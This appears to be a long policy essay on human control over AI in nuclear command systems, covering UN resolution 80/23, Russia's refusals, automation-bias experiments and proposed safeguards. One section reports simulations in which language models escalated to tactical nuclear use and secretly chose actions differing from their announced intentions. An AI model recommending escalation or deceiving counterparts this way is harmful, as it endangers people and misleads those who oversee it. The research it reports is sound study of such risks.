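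Two researchers in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts have proposed next steps that would require more trust. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two countries to rule out attacks by autonomous AI on each other's nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on those systems. As AsiaOne reports, a country under attack might struggle to tell a malfunction from an order. It would also struggle to tell whether its rival had broken the rule. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

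## Russia's refusals and the United Nations votes, 2024 to 2026

Russia had no part in the sentence on human control that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in Lima in November 2024. In a similar move a year later, Mexico asked the UN General Assembly to call for human control over nuclear command systems. Russia, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

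### What Mexico proposed

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025 and submitted its draft resolution in October. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) names 15 other sponsors, including Austria, Brazil, Indonesia, Ireland and Kazakhstan. None of the 16 sponsors has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO. The Assembly had addressed military AI in general in resolution 79/239 in December 2024, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes Mexico's text as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command.

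The final text, resolution 80/23, is short. In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), four operative paragraphs, the numbered ones that set out what the Assembly wants, follow a longer preamble:

1. The Assembly demands that humans keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated.
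2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this and putting it into practice, and affirming that AI-equipped systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to tell relevant forums about these measures, voluntarily and without harm to national security.
3. It stresses an urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which governments would develop in existing disarmament forums.
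4. It puts the subject on the agenda for its next session, in autumn 2026.

Paragraph 1 covers whole command systems, from satellites to launch crews, which is about as broad as a limit could be. Paragraph 2 adds a much narrower promise about who starts a decision. Neither paragraph defines control, so a government could let software assess an attack and rank the options, have an officer monitor the screens, and argue that it had met both. The resolution is not binding, even though it uses the word "demands".

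Mexico tried hard to make the text acceptable. It told the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that the draft would cost nothing and create no new body. The preamble takes note of the Lima sentence and of the broader French and British pledge. Egypt voted for the resolution but regretted that it had become much less ambitious during the consultations. Its delegate complained that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back".

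### Who voted how

The First Committee adopted the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. That date comes from the UN's own record, though some later accounts give 6 November. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as one of more than 60 disarmament texts, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives the final vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions.

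The committee also held separate votes on a preamble paragraph about AI's technical failings, such as malfunction, intrusion and made-up outputs, and on operative paragraph 4, which only put the subject on the next year's agenda. The table shows how the nuclear-armed states voted in committee.

| State | AI's technical failings | Next year's agenda | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
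| France | Against | Against | Against |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | Abstained |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Against |
| United States | Against | Against | Against |

Argentina and Burundi cast the other two votes against the whole text. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from the Singapore research school RSIS, confirms that all the nuclear-weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained in the full Assembly vote.

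Most allies of the three Western powers abstained rather than join them in opposition or support Mexico. All 29 other NATO members abstained, accounting for most of the 44 abstentions. Japan and South Korea, which also rely on American nuclear protection, abstained too. Australia relies on the same protection but voted in favour.

Russia was isolated even among its friends. Belarus, its closest ally, abstained. Iran and Cuba voted in favour, and Kazakhstan, a military ally, was one of the original sponsors.

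Many more governments supported texts on military AI that didn't single out nuclear command. In the same committee, a resolution on AI in the military domain passed by 163 votes to 5 and one on autonomous weapons by 156 to 5, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Mexico's text on nuclear command received about 40 to 50 fewer votes in favor. Most of the difference came from abstentions, many by states that have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's.

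### The reasons they gave

Russia explained its vote the day before, in a speech recorded in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate called it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear command from the wider question of strategic stability, a term Russia uses for the whole balance of forces that might tempt one side to strike first. He thought nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any discussion of the subject because the issues were extremely sensitive. He also called the initiative "clearly premature", since states had no shared definition of AI or of human control. Without these definitions, he argued, any declaration would be speculative and open to varied interpretations. He urged other delegations to vote against the initiative.

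After the vote, France delivered a joint statement on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States. The three countries made one objection to the resolution, that it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and repeated their 2022 pledge. The United States therefore still endorsed the pledge's broad wording in October 2025, about seven months before its report to the NPT conference left out the phrase "all actions critical to".

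Their objection is partly right. The preamble does mention opportunities from AI, but mainly for verifying and otherwise supporting disarmament. It doesn't mention reducing false alarms, the benefit military planners most often claim.

The complaint about balance is a weak reason for voting no, because other governments shared it and voted differently. Australia wanted more balance and more about AI's opportunities, but voted in favour. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland thought the text could have better explained how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but also voted in favour. Japan cited the need to balance risks and opportunities when it abstained. The three powers probably had a further reason, which the United States may have hinted at when it opposed the more general resolution on military AI.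 The Arms Control Association quotes the American warning that that resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

India combined the Western argument with part of the Russian one. Its delegate told the committee that AI might improve nuclear command, that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology, and that states still lacked a common understanding of some concepts. Despite these objections, India abstained. It also said that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". That wording is close to South Asia Monitor's version of what India's foreign secretary said three months later, and it makes it more likely that India's pledge covers only the final decision.

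China's and Pakistan's reasons are less clear. Both spoke on 30 October about other nuclear drafts without mentioning Mexico's, and neither spoke when delegations explained their nuclear votes on 3 November. In its comments on a Japanese draft, China objected to turning nuclear transparency into a uniform standard and wanted each state to decide voluntarily, according to its own conditions. It may have had the same objection to paragraph 2 of Mexico's text, which urges states to publish their policies, although that paragraph also leaves a good deal to each state. China had no obvious objection to the principle, because the preamble quotes a sentence of China's own from Lima.

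Pakistan was the only nuclear-armed state to support the passage on AI's technical failings. It seems to have accepted Mexico's account of the danger but not the remedy. One possible reason is that Pakistan rejects the NPT as discriminatory, and the phrase "nuclear-weapon States" and the reference to meetings of treaty parties recall that treaty. Israel and North Korea also explained their votes on other drafts on 30 October without mentioning this one.

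Some supporters were critical as well. Switzerland pointed out that the resolution didn't address what is distinctive about human control in the nuclear field or give concrete steps for the follow-up. It abstained on the passage about technical failings, which in its view mixed general computer risks with those specific to AI and might overstate how directly an AI error could cause a nuclear incident. These criticisms are more useful to a future negotiator than the joint Western statement because they show what a better text would need.

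### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's parties held their review conference in spring 2026. Review conferences work by consensus, so a single government can keep a sentence out of the final document, which it cannot do in the General Assembly. The 2026 conference failed to agree on any final document, mainly because of a dispute over Iran.

Separately from the dispute over Iran, negotiators weakened the wording on human control during drafting and then dropped it. Russia was among those who opposed it. Agreement on Iran would not have restored the wording, and the conference might have adopted a document that didn't mention human control. If Russia had accepted the wording, the conference would still have failed to adopt the draft because of the dispute over Iran.

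Russia's opposition is odd because its own report to the same conference affirmed "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons". Six months earlier, the General Assembly had urged nuclear-weapon states to publish such policies, and Russia had voted against the request. Its report met roughly half of that request but left open the practical question of where in the chain a human must be involved.

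The report is also hard to reconcile with Russia's argument in October 2025 that any declaration without agreed definitions is speculative and open to varied interpretations. Russia's own declaration defines neither AI nor involvement, so the same objection applies to it.

Russia's conduct makes more sense if its main concern is control over the wording. Russia chose the phrase in its national report, can interpret it as it likes and can replace it in the next report. If the phrase were in a shared document, more than 180 other governments could cite it and ask how Russia was complying. Later conferences might also repeat and strengthen it.

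Nuclear-armed states worry about shared texts acquiring force in this way. In the statement explaining their votes on Mexico's draft, the three Western powers also insisted that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons doesn't contribute to customary international law, the rules that grow out of what states consistently do and accept as binding. Pakistan, India and Israel told the committee that the ban treaty didn't bind them, and Pakistan and Israel added that it didn't contribute to customary law. A government that wants no legal duty on AI has a reason to block even a few sentences about it in a conference document, though such a text is far from a treaty.

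### From Geneva to the autumn session

After the conference, governments met in Geneva in June 2026 to exchange views on military AI. They talked mostly about conventional war, but many participants stressed that humans must make decisions on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that they considered responses ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge. That same month, Russia demanded a shared "basic language", nearly repeating the argument it had made against Mexico's draft eight months earlier.

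Resolution 80/23 had guaranteed the subject a place on the General Assembly's agenda that autumn, but a country still had to draft a new resolution and find votes for it. If Mexico or another country did so, the result had attracted little press coverage by early December.

Late that November, a different committee of the Assembly approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes a text that would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, reports that the draft was Russia's and that it supports a UN scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue about governing it. Russia is evidently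 willing to have the UN discuss AI, and to push a text through on a divided vote, when the text excludes military AI.

Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) and the Associated Press both identify Russia as an obstacle at the Geneva review conference on autonomous weapons.

### Why Russia refuses

Russia complains openly about rules that Western governments write. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, delivered shortly before the UN vote, Konstantin Vorontsov (2025), a senior arms control official at the Russian foreign ministry, accused "some States" of moving military AI into "new, non-inclusive fora". He evidently meant gatherings such as the REAIM summits on military AI. He said that a small group agrees on standards in private and then asks everyone else to approve them. He also dismissed reports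 by expert bodies attached to such summits as biased.

The complaint has some basis, since most UN members had no part in writing those declarations. But it can't explain the vote on resolution 80/23, which was hardly a Western project. Mexico's text had sponsors from Latin America, Africa, Asia, the Pacific and neutral Europe, and the three Western nuclear powers opposed it too.

Russia's preference for other forums explains more of its opposition. Vorontsov called the expert group on autonomous weapons the best place to discuss military AI, and also suggested the UN Disarmament Commission, an advisory body that all member states can attend. Both decide by consensus, which he saw as an advantage because it takes every state's views into account. Consensus also lets Russia block anything it dislikes. A resolution needs only a majority, so Russia could not stop Mexico's text by voting against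 it.

Russia also resisted opening negotiations in the forum it had recommended, the group of experts on autonomous weapons. Vorontsov had said in October 2025 that he expected the group to reach substantive results by the end of 2026. The group's remit also covers only conventional weapons, not nuclear command.

Russia's position on who should take part is also inconsistent. On 27 October Vorontsov objected that the summits excluded most UN members. Three days later, a Russian delegate argued that AI in nuclear command was mainly a matter for states with nuclear weapons, which would also exclude most UN members. The second view is defensible, since only those states have nuclear command systems to limit and secrets to protect. Australia expressed a milder version of it, calling nuclear-weapon states integral to any future discussions. But the major nuclear powers aren't holding talks on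 AI in nuclear command, and Russia hasn't announced a proposal to start them.

The demand to treat AI together with strategic stability also has some merit, since Russia, like China, might worry more about American software that tracks mobile missiles than about American command systems. But Russia doesn't always insist on settling everything at once. President Putin's offer on New START, about a month before the vote, didn't depend on a wider agreement.

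The remaining explanation is that Russia wants to keep freedom of action. Vorontsov repeated Russia's position that AI weapons need no new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. He added that such weapons could be more accurate than human operators. He was speaking about weapons in general, but the same view applied to nuclear forces would leave Russia free to keep Perimeter.

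The table compares six texts from 2025 and 2026 to see which feature best predicts Russia's response.

| Text | Western-led | Russia could block it | Sets a shared standard for Russia's forces | Russia's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 80/23 | No | No | Yes | Voted against |
| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | Largely | No | Yes | Did not endorse |
| NPT conference wording on human control | No | Yes | Yes | Opposed |
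| Autonomous weapons mandate, November 2026 | No | Yes | Yes, eventually | Weakened |
| Russia's national report, 2026 | No | Wrote it | No, Russia interprets it | Made the pledge |
| UN draft on non-military AI, November 2026 | No | No | No | Proposed it |

Western leadership explains only one of the four refusals. The power to block explains little, because Russia resisted two texts that it could block and two that it couldn't. All four would have set, or led to, a standard for Russian forces that other governments could cite. With only six cases, someone who compared them on other features might find a different pattern. But Russia's wish to keep its freedom of action is the only one of these explanations that also accounts for the contradiction between its national report and its conduct at the conference.

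Russia has accepted limits on its freedom of action in exchange for limits on others, though. For more than a decade it accepted New START's caps on its most important weapons because the United States accepted the same ones. If Moscow expects to negotiate with Washington again, it may have a further reason to withhold a promise on nuclear AI, which it might later trade for something such as limits on missile defence. The promise would be useful in such a trade because Russia has already made a loose version of it and might lose little by making it firmer.

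There is little evidence that Russia is withholding its agreement as a bargaining chip. Its wish to discuss the subject among nuclear-armed states, as part of a larger package, is what one would expect if it hoped to trade. But Russia has never said publicly what it wants in return, and it can trade its agreement only if the other side wants it. In October 2025 the United States voted against the same resolution.

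Verification would be a problem even if the two did negotiate. On the day it explained its opposition to Mexico's draft, Russia also rejected a proposed UN group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. It argued that such work makes no sense until states know the terms of a specific agreement, and warned that it would give no weight to anything the group produced without Russian experts. Together with its position on AI, this means that experts can't prepare verification methods until there is an agreement to verify, states can't discuss an agreement until they share definitions, and they can't settle the definitions without Russia's consent.

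### How much depends on Russia

Russia's vote made almost no difference in the General Assembly. If Russia alone had switched to yes in the committee, the resolution would have passed by 116 to 7 instead of 115 to 8. It would still have been non-binding, and eight of the nine nuclear-armed states would still have withheld their support.

Russia's objection mattered much more at the NPT conference, because the rules let it keep the wording out. But the conference collapsed over Iran, so it is impossible to say that Russia prevented an agreed sentence. Its objection did deprive supporters of a late draft containing language that none of the five nuclear-weapon states had rejected. Diplomats often start the next negotiation from such a text.

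Britain, France and the United States voted no, as Russia did, but on substance they were closer to Mexico than Russia was. As they voted, they repeated their own pledge, which was broader than the Lima sentence. Russia had no comparable pledge at the time, and it challenged the whole basis of the discussion by denying that states knew what human control meant.

It is less clear that they were any closer to a treaty. They voted against paragraph 4, which would have committed them to little more than another debate. Washington's vote may have an innocent explanation, since it told the same committee that it wanted fewer annual votes on nuclear resolutions that seldom change. But it has also warned against global governance of AI and declined to endorse the REAIM declaration in February 2026. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven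 commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which is fairer than blaming any one capital.

If the United States offered a binding limit and Russia refused, there would probably be no such limit on the two largest arsenals, because neither country is likely to accept one without the other. By early December 2026 the United States had made no such offer in public. Russia's resistance to shared language on human control is well documented, but its response to a concrete and reciprocal American proposal has not been tested.

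## Whether a limit would bind anything real

Even a treaty that Russia and the United States both accepted might change nothing. Some sceptics argue that a ban on automated launch would forbid something no government intends to do. Others think it would not cover the software that matters, or that a frightened government would break it. They object mainly to the narrow limit, which covers only the launch decision.

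### Banning what no leader wants

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues most bluntly that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to let a machine make the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. On this view, Biden and Xi agreed so easily on human control because neither had ever considered anything else. The commentary recommends dropping "purely symbolic measures" and regulating hypersonic missiles instead, because they could cut a leader's decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

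It also argues that militaries don't need AI for this job. They want it for finding and striking thousands of moving targets, whereas nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI proposals found none for nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence because the requests were public, and a military would be unlikely to publicize such a project.

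The argument is convincing for a leader who is alive, informed and in contact with his forces. But a leader who would never give up the decision may still want a machine to retaliate if he is dead, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. Two American writers, Lowther and McGiffin, proposed in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI because warning times were shrinking, a concern AI Frontiers also raises. Few experts agree with them, but the proposal shows that incentives can change. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) add in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a dictator who fears a coup might automate his nuclear forces so that he needs to trust fewer officers.

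A government might also automate its forces to make its threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In one version, President Putin threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened with missiles or strike aircraft, but kept the final decision for himself. In another, a computer would fire automatically. Among 800 British adults, those who read about the computer put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher. Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with milder wording on about 1,060 more adults and on 117 members of Parliament. All three studies gave some support to the idea that automated threats are more credible or effective, though Schwartz and Horowitz describe the results as somewhat inconsistent.

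The experiment may overstate the advantage, because participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove that to its enemies. The members of the public, though not the politicians, also thought an automated system more likely to cause a nuclear accident, which might discourage a leader from building one.

Governments could also arrive at automated launch without choosing it. Software might first draft the launch order, later fill in the strike option it ranks highest, and finally send the order after a minute unless an officer cancels it. Each change saves a few seconds, and an official could defend each as a small upgrade. The last one moves the officer from being "in the loop", where he must approve the order, to being "on the loop", where he can only cancel it. A ban would give engineers and lawyers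 a reason to stop before that last change, even in a government that had never planned to make it, but it would not prevent the earlier ones.

Israel and North Korea have made no public pledge of human control. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. This may mean only that officers would follow standing orders, but nobody outside the country can be sure. The weakest reply to AI Frontiers is that a treaty could turn a promise by seven governments into a rule for all nine. That would require Israel and North Korea to join, and both voted against Mexico's resolution in committee. North Korea has also left a nuclear treaty before.

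If no leader wants automated launch, states should at least lose little by accepting a ban. Its main drawback would be taking diplomats' time away from other issues, such as hypersonic missiles.

### The danger in warning and advice

Shanahan agrees that automated launch is a grave risk but calls it "relatively easy to proscribe". He worries more about AI that shapes what leaders believe, sometimes without their knowledge. One of his examples is AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own. He expects militaries to use them for intelligence analysis and warns that it is much harder to enforce prohibitions on an agent than to give it a task.

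Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but "insufficient". He fears that commanders under pressure will get a menu of responses from an algorithm and overlook better ones a person might have thought of. A narrow ban would still allow algorithms to supply these menus.

A narrow ban doesn't prevent governments from adding further rules later, as supporters can point out, but governments might treat it as the whole solution and pay less attention to AI used for warning and advice. How much this would matter depends on how readily people accept a machine's advice and how good that advice is. Researchers have run experiments on both.

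### How far people defer to machines

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants had ten seconds, or seven in some rounds, to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

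People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time after getting its advice. The rate rose to 25 percent among people who knew a little more, then fell to 16 percent among those who knew the most. Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was often right. Still, the pattern suggests that knowing a little about AI makes people more willing to rely on it than knowing almost nothing or knowing a lot.

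In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Those are shares of all the trials counted, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

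Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap, but they cannot prove it because the two surveys took place three years apart, and many people became more familiar with AI in that time.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI's advice differed from the participant's first answer, but their totals roughly match the total number of easier trials with AI advice. If they included trials in which the advice matched the first answer, many of the participants counted as rejecting correct advice were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

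However, distrusting a computer can get people killed. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, didn't believe it.

These results suggest that people don't automatically obey a machine, and that some groups resist bad advice better than others. But Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their count of errors. In those rounds an important feature of the aircraft was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice against the picture. A president facing a missile alert is in much the same position, because the president can't see the missiles and depends on other people's summaries of what the sensors detected.

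The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, which is sensible if the testing was good. Military warning software would presumably come with the same assurance, even though nobody can test it in a real nuclear attack. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people mistakenly trusted automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

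The timing of AI advice can also affect how much people rely on it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes an online experiment with eight groups of participants, half of which worked against a timer. Some participants saw the AI's advice before making their own judgement and others only afterwards. Those who saw it first worked faster but over-relied on it more often, with or without the timer. The researchers call part of their evidence limited, and their participants were not making military decisions. Even so, the result suggests that warning crews could reduce over-reliance by judging the sensor data before looking at the machine's rating.

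### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have studied the advice itself by asking large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to handle imaginary nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate accidents.

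Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to de-escalate.

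Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is worrying because nuclear command always involves a deadline. But the games with deadlines also had different plots, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the plot. The sample is also small, since each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

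AI Frontiers repeats a widely reported claim that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time. In Payne's summary, that figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which include alerts and posturing as well as attacks.

A larger study found much less escalation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation in a crisis, and varied the country being advised and some of the wording. They gave each version to eight American and Chinese models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among taking no forceful action, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats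 were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

The two studies partly measure different things. Payne counts the games in which a model used a nuclear weapon, and each game gives it many chances to do so. If a model used one on 2 percent of turns, independently each time, it would do so at least once in 28 percent of 16-turn games. The actual rates were 64 to 86 percent, so something else must have raised them. The models were playing to win against an opponent that was also escalating, and the game assigned them personalities, some of them reckless. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, with no opponent responding to it.

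For a president's advisers, the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found may matter more than the average. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not others. Sentences describing a threat to the nation's survival and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. Which country the models advised mattered more. Averaged over the models, the rate was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

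Simulations like these can show that a model's advice is unstable or changes under a deadline. They give good reason to test a model many times, under many conditions, before anyone relies on it. But they don't show what a president would do with the advice. They also reveal little about early warning, because recognising missiles in satellite data is a different job from playing a national leader. Even a model used for advice would be adapted by the military and given military instructions and documents, which could make it behave quite differently.

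It is also hard to tell whether the models are worse than people. Jensen and colleagues didn't put their questions to human experts. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China conflict without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. That finding supports keeping models away from strike options, but the comparison can't be repeated for a real nuclear war.

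### Whether a frightened state would obey

A government that fears losing its nuclear forces in a surprise attack has the strongest reason to automate. Horowitz and colleagues argue that such a state would be the most willing to accept the risks, because it might otherwise lose its ability to retaliate. Su and colleagues also warn that fear of falling behind could push a state to automate more of its forces. A sceptic can conclude that a ban would restrain only the governments that feel safe, which have little reason to automate anyway.

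The sceptic is probably right that no treaty would stop a government from switching on an automatic launcher it already has if it believes an attack is about to begin. But a government can't build a reliable launcher in the middle of a crisis. The system needs sensors, communication links and launch equipment that work together, and it takes years of funding and testing. A ban would have its effect during those years. Officials would have to hide the programme from their own legislature or persuade it to break a treaty, and engineers designing a new system would have a legal reason to require a person's approval before a launch.

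This reply works better for democracies than for governments that can easily keep a programme secret, and better for hardware than for software. If a launch system had an adjustable setting for human approval, as the Pentagon wants for its missile-warning software, a frightened government could change it in minutes. To be useful in a crisis, a ban would therefore have to forbid building the automatic setting, and preferably require a physical switch that only a person can close.

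A government that fears losing its ability to retaliate also has other ways to protect it. It can move missiles onto submarines or trucks, or authorize trusted officers to fire if the capital is destroyed, as American presidents did during the Cold War. An officer might misjudge the situation or act without permission, but a person would still make the decision. So a ban on automated launch wouldn't force a government to choose between obeying the law and being able to retaliate. A small nuclear power that can't afford submarines would have fewer alternatives, and its promise to obey the ban would be the least reliable.

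### Six minutes and a 95 percent rating

Suppose satellites detect what look like missiles heading for the United States. The president joins the emergency conference with six minutes left to order a launch before the silos are hit. An AI system has combined the available data and rates an attack as 95 percent likely. The president listens, picks an option and reads out the code. The government has complied with a narrow limit that only requires a human to make the decision, but it is less clear whether the president really controlled the outcome.

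A president might take the rating to mean that 95 out of 100 such alerts are real attacks. That could be true only in tests with simulated attacks, because there have never been any real ones. As the false-alarm arithmetic showed, the true chance would also depend heavily on whether there was already a crisis. Six minutes is too short to explain all this to someone hearing the number for the first time.

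Even an accurate rating wouldn't settle what to do. Let B be the benefit of launching immediately instead of waiting if the attack is real, and C the harm of launching if it is not. At 95 percent, launching immediately is better only if:

0.95B > 0.05C

In other words, C must be less than 19 times B. If the attack is real, waiting may cost the United States its silo missiles, but its submarines can still retaliate. If the attack isn't real, launching starts a nuclear war. That seems more than 19 times worse than losing the silo missiles, so the president should probably wait. A military planner might object that an immediate launch could also destroy unfired enemy missiles, which would save lives and make B larger. The rating doesn't measure B or C, and a president who looked only at the 95 percent could easily overlook the possibility of waiting.

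Additional rules could increase the president's actual control. The table lists some possible rules, with a judgement of how likely a nuclear-armed state is to accept each.

| Rule | What it would change | Main objection | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers record their own assessment before seeing the AI's rating | The president hears an independent human opinion | It takes time, unless a second crew does it | Good |
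| Briefers report satellite and radar evidence separately and explain what AI contributed | The president can tell whether two sensors agree | The briefing becomes longer | Good |
| Leaders and crews practise with ratings that are sometimes wrong | They are readier to question the rating | It takes up leaders' time | Good |
| Every briefing includes the option of waiting | The president knows that launching at once isn't the only choice | An enemy might doubt that the president would launch quickly | Fair |
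| Independent auditors examine the AI system | Somebody may find faults before a crisis | They would see closely guarded secrets | Fair for a state's own auditors, poor for foreign ones |
| No launch before a nuclear explosion confirms the attack | The six-minute deadline disappears | Silo missiles might be lost | Poor for some states |

The first two rules would probably help most for the effort they require. A crew that assessed the alert without the AI might tell the president that satellites had detected something but no radar had confirmed it, which is more useful than a single percentage. The crew could work at the same time as the AI, so the president needn't lose any of the six minutes. Shanahan's proposal to disclose any use of generative AI belongs with these rules. If a language model had helped with the briefing, staff could run it several times and tell the president whether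 its answers agreed.

Practice would be valuable because a president may otherwise first see such a rating in a real emergency. Exercises could include one alert that the AI gets wrong with high confidence and another that it gets right but the officers doubt. The West Point results give some reason to think training helps, although they don't isolate its effect.

These rules are easier to accept than a ban on AI in warning because they let engineers keep improving the software. They are also mostly procedures, so a government could promise to follow them without revealing where its sensors are or how its codes work. Other governments would have little way of checking compliance, but a state would lose little if a rival secretly skipped the exercises, and it would still benefit from its own.

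Kimball would go further and have military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent auditors checking that they follow good practice. He also proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could, for example, prevent a warning system from preparing a launch order by itself. Firebreaks would help against gradual automation, but not in the six-minute case, where the danger is that the president, who has the authority to launch, trusts a bad assessment.

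The last rule would help the president most, because it removes the deadline. Kimball favours a less strict version, in which nuclear-armed states take steps away from plans for prompt retaliation. Britain could accept the strict rule most easily, since all its nuclear weapons are on submarines. China's no-first-use pledge is compatible with the strict rule, but its reported interest in launching on warning conflicts with it. The United States and Russia would give up the most, because both keep many of their warheads on missiles in silos. Washington is replacing its silo missiles with new ones, so its reason for wanting to launch within minutes will probably last for decades.

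## Whether declarations can replace a treaty

Most of the rules that would help a president with six minutes to decide are procedures, which a government could promise in a public statement. Seven governments have already promised something close to the narrow limit on automated launch. If states make such promises without a treaty, it isn't obvious what they would gain from spending years negotiating one.

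### The case for promising informally

The political scientist Charles Lipson's 1991 article *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* gives four reasons governments choose informal agreements: to avoid conspicuous pledges, to avoid ratification, to keep terms easy to change and to reach agreement quickly. One of his cases is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. A treaty would have taken too long and would have made public a concession he wanted to hide.

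All four reasons apply to AI in nuclear command. The technology changes so fast that a text drafted in 2026 might make little sense by 2030. An informal promise needs no inspectors. It can also be made quickly, as when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on their sentence about human control at a single meeting.

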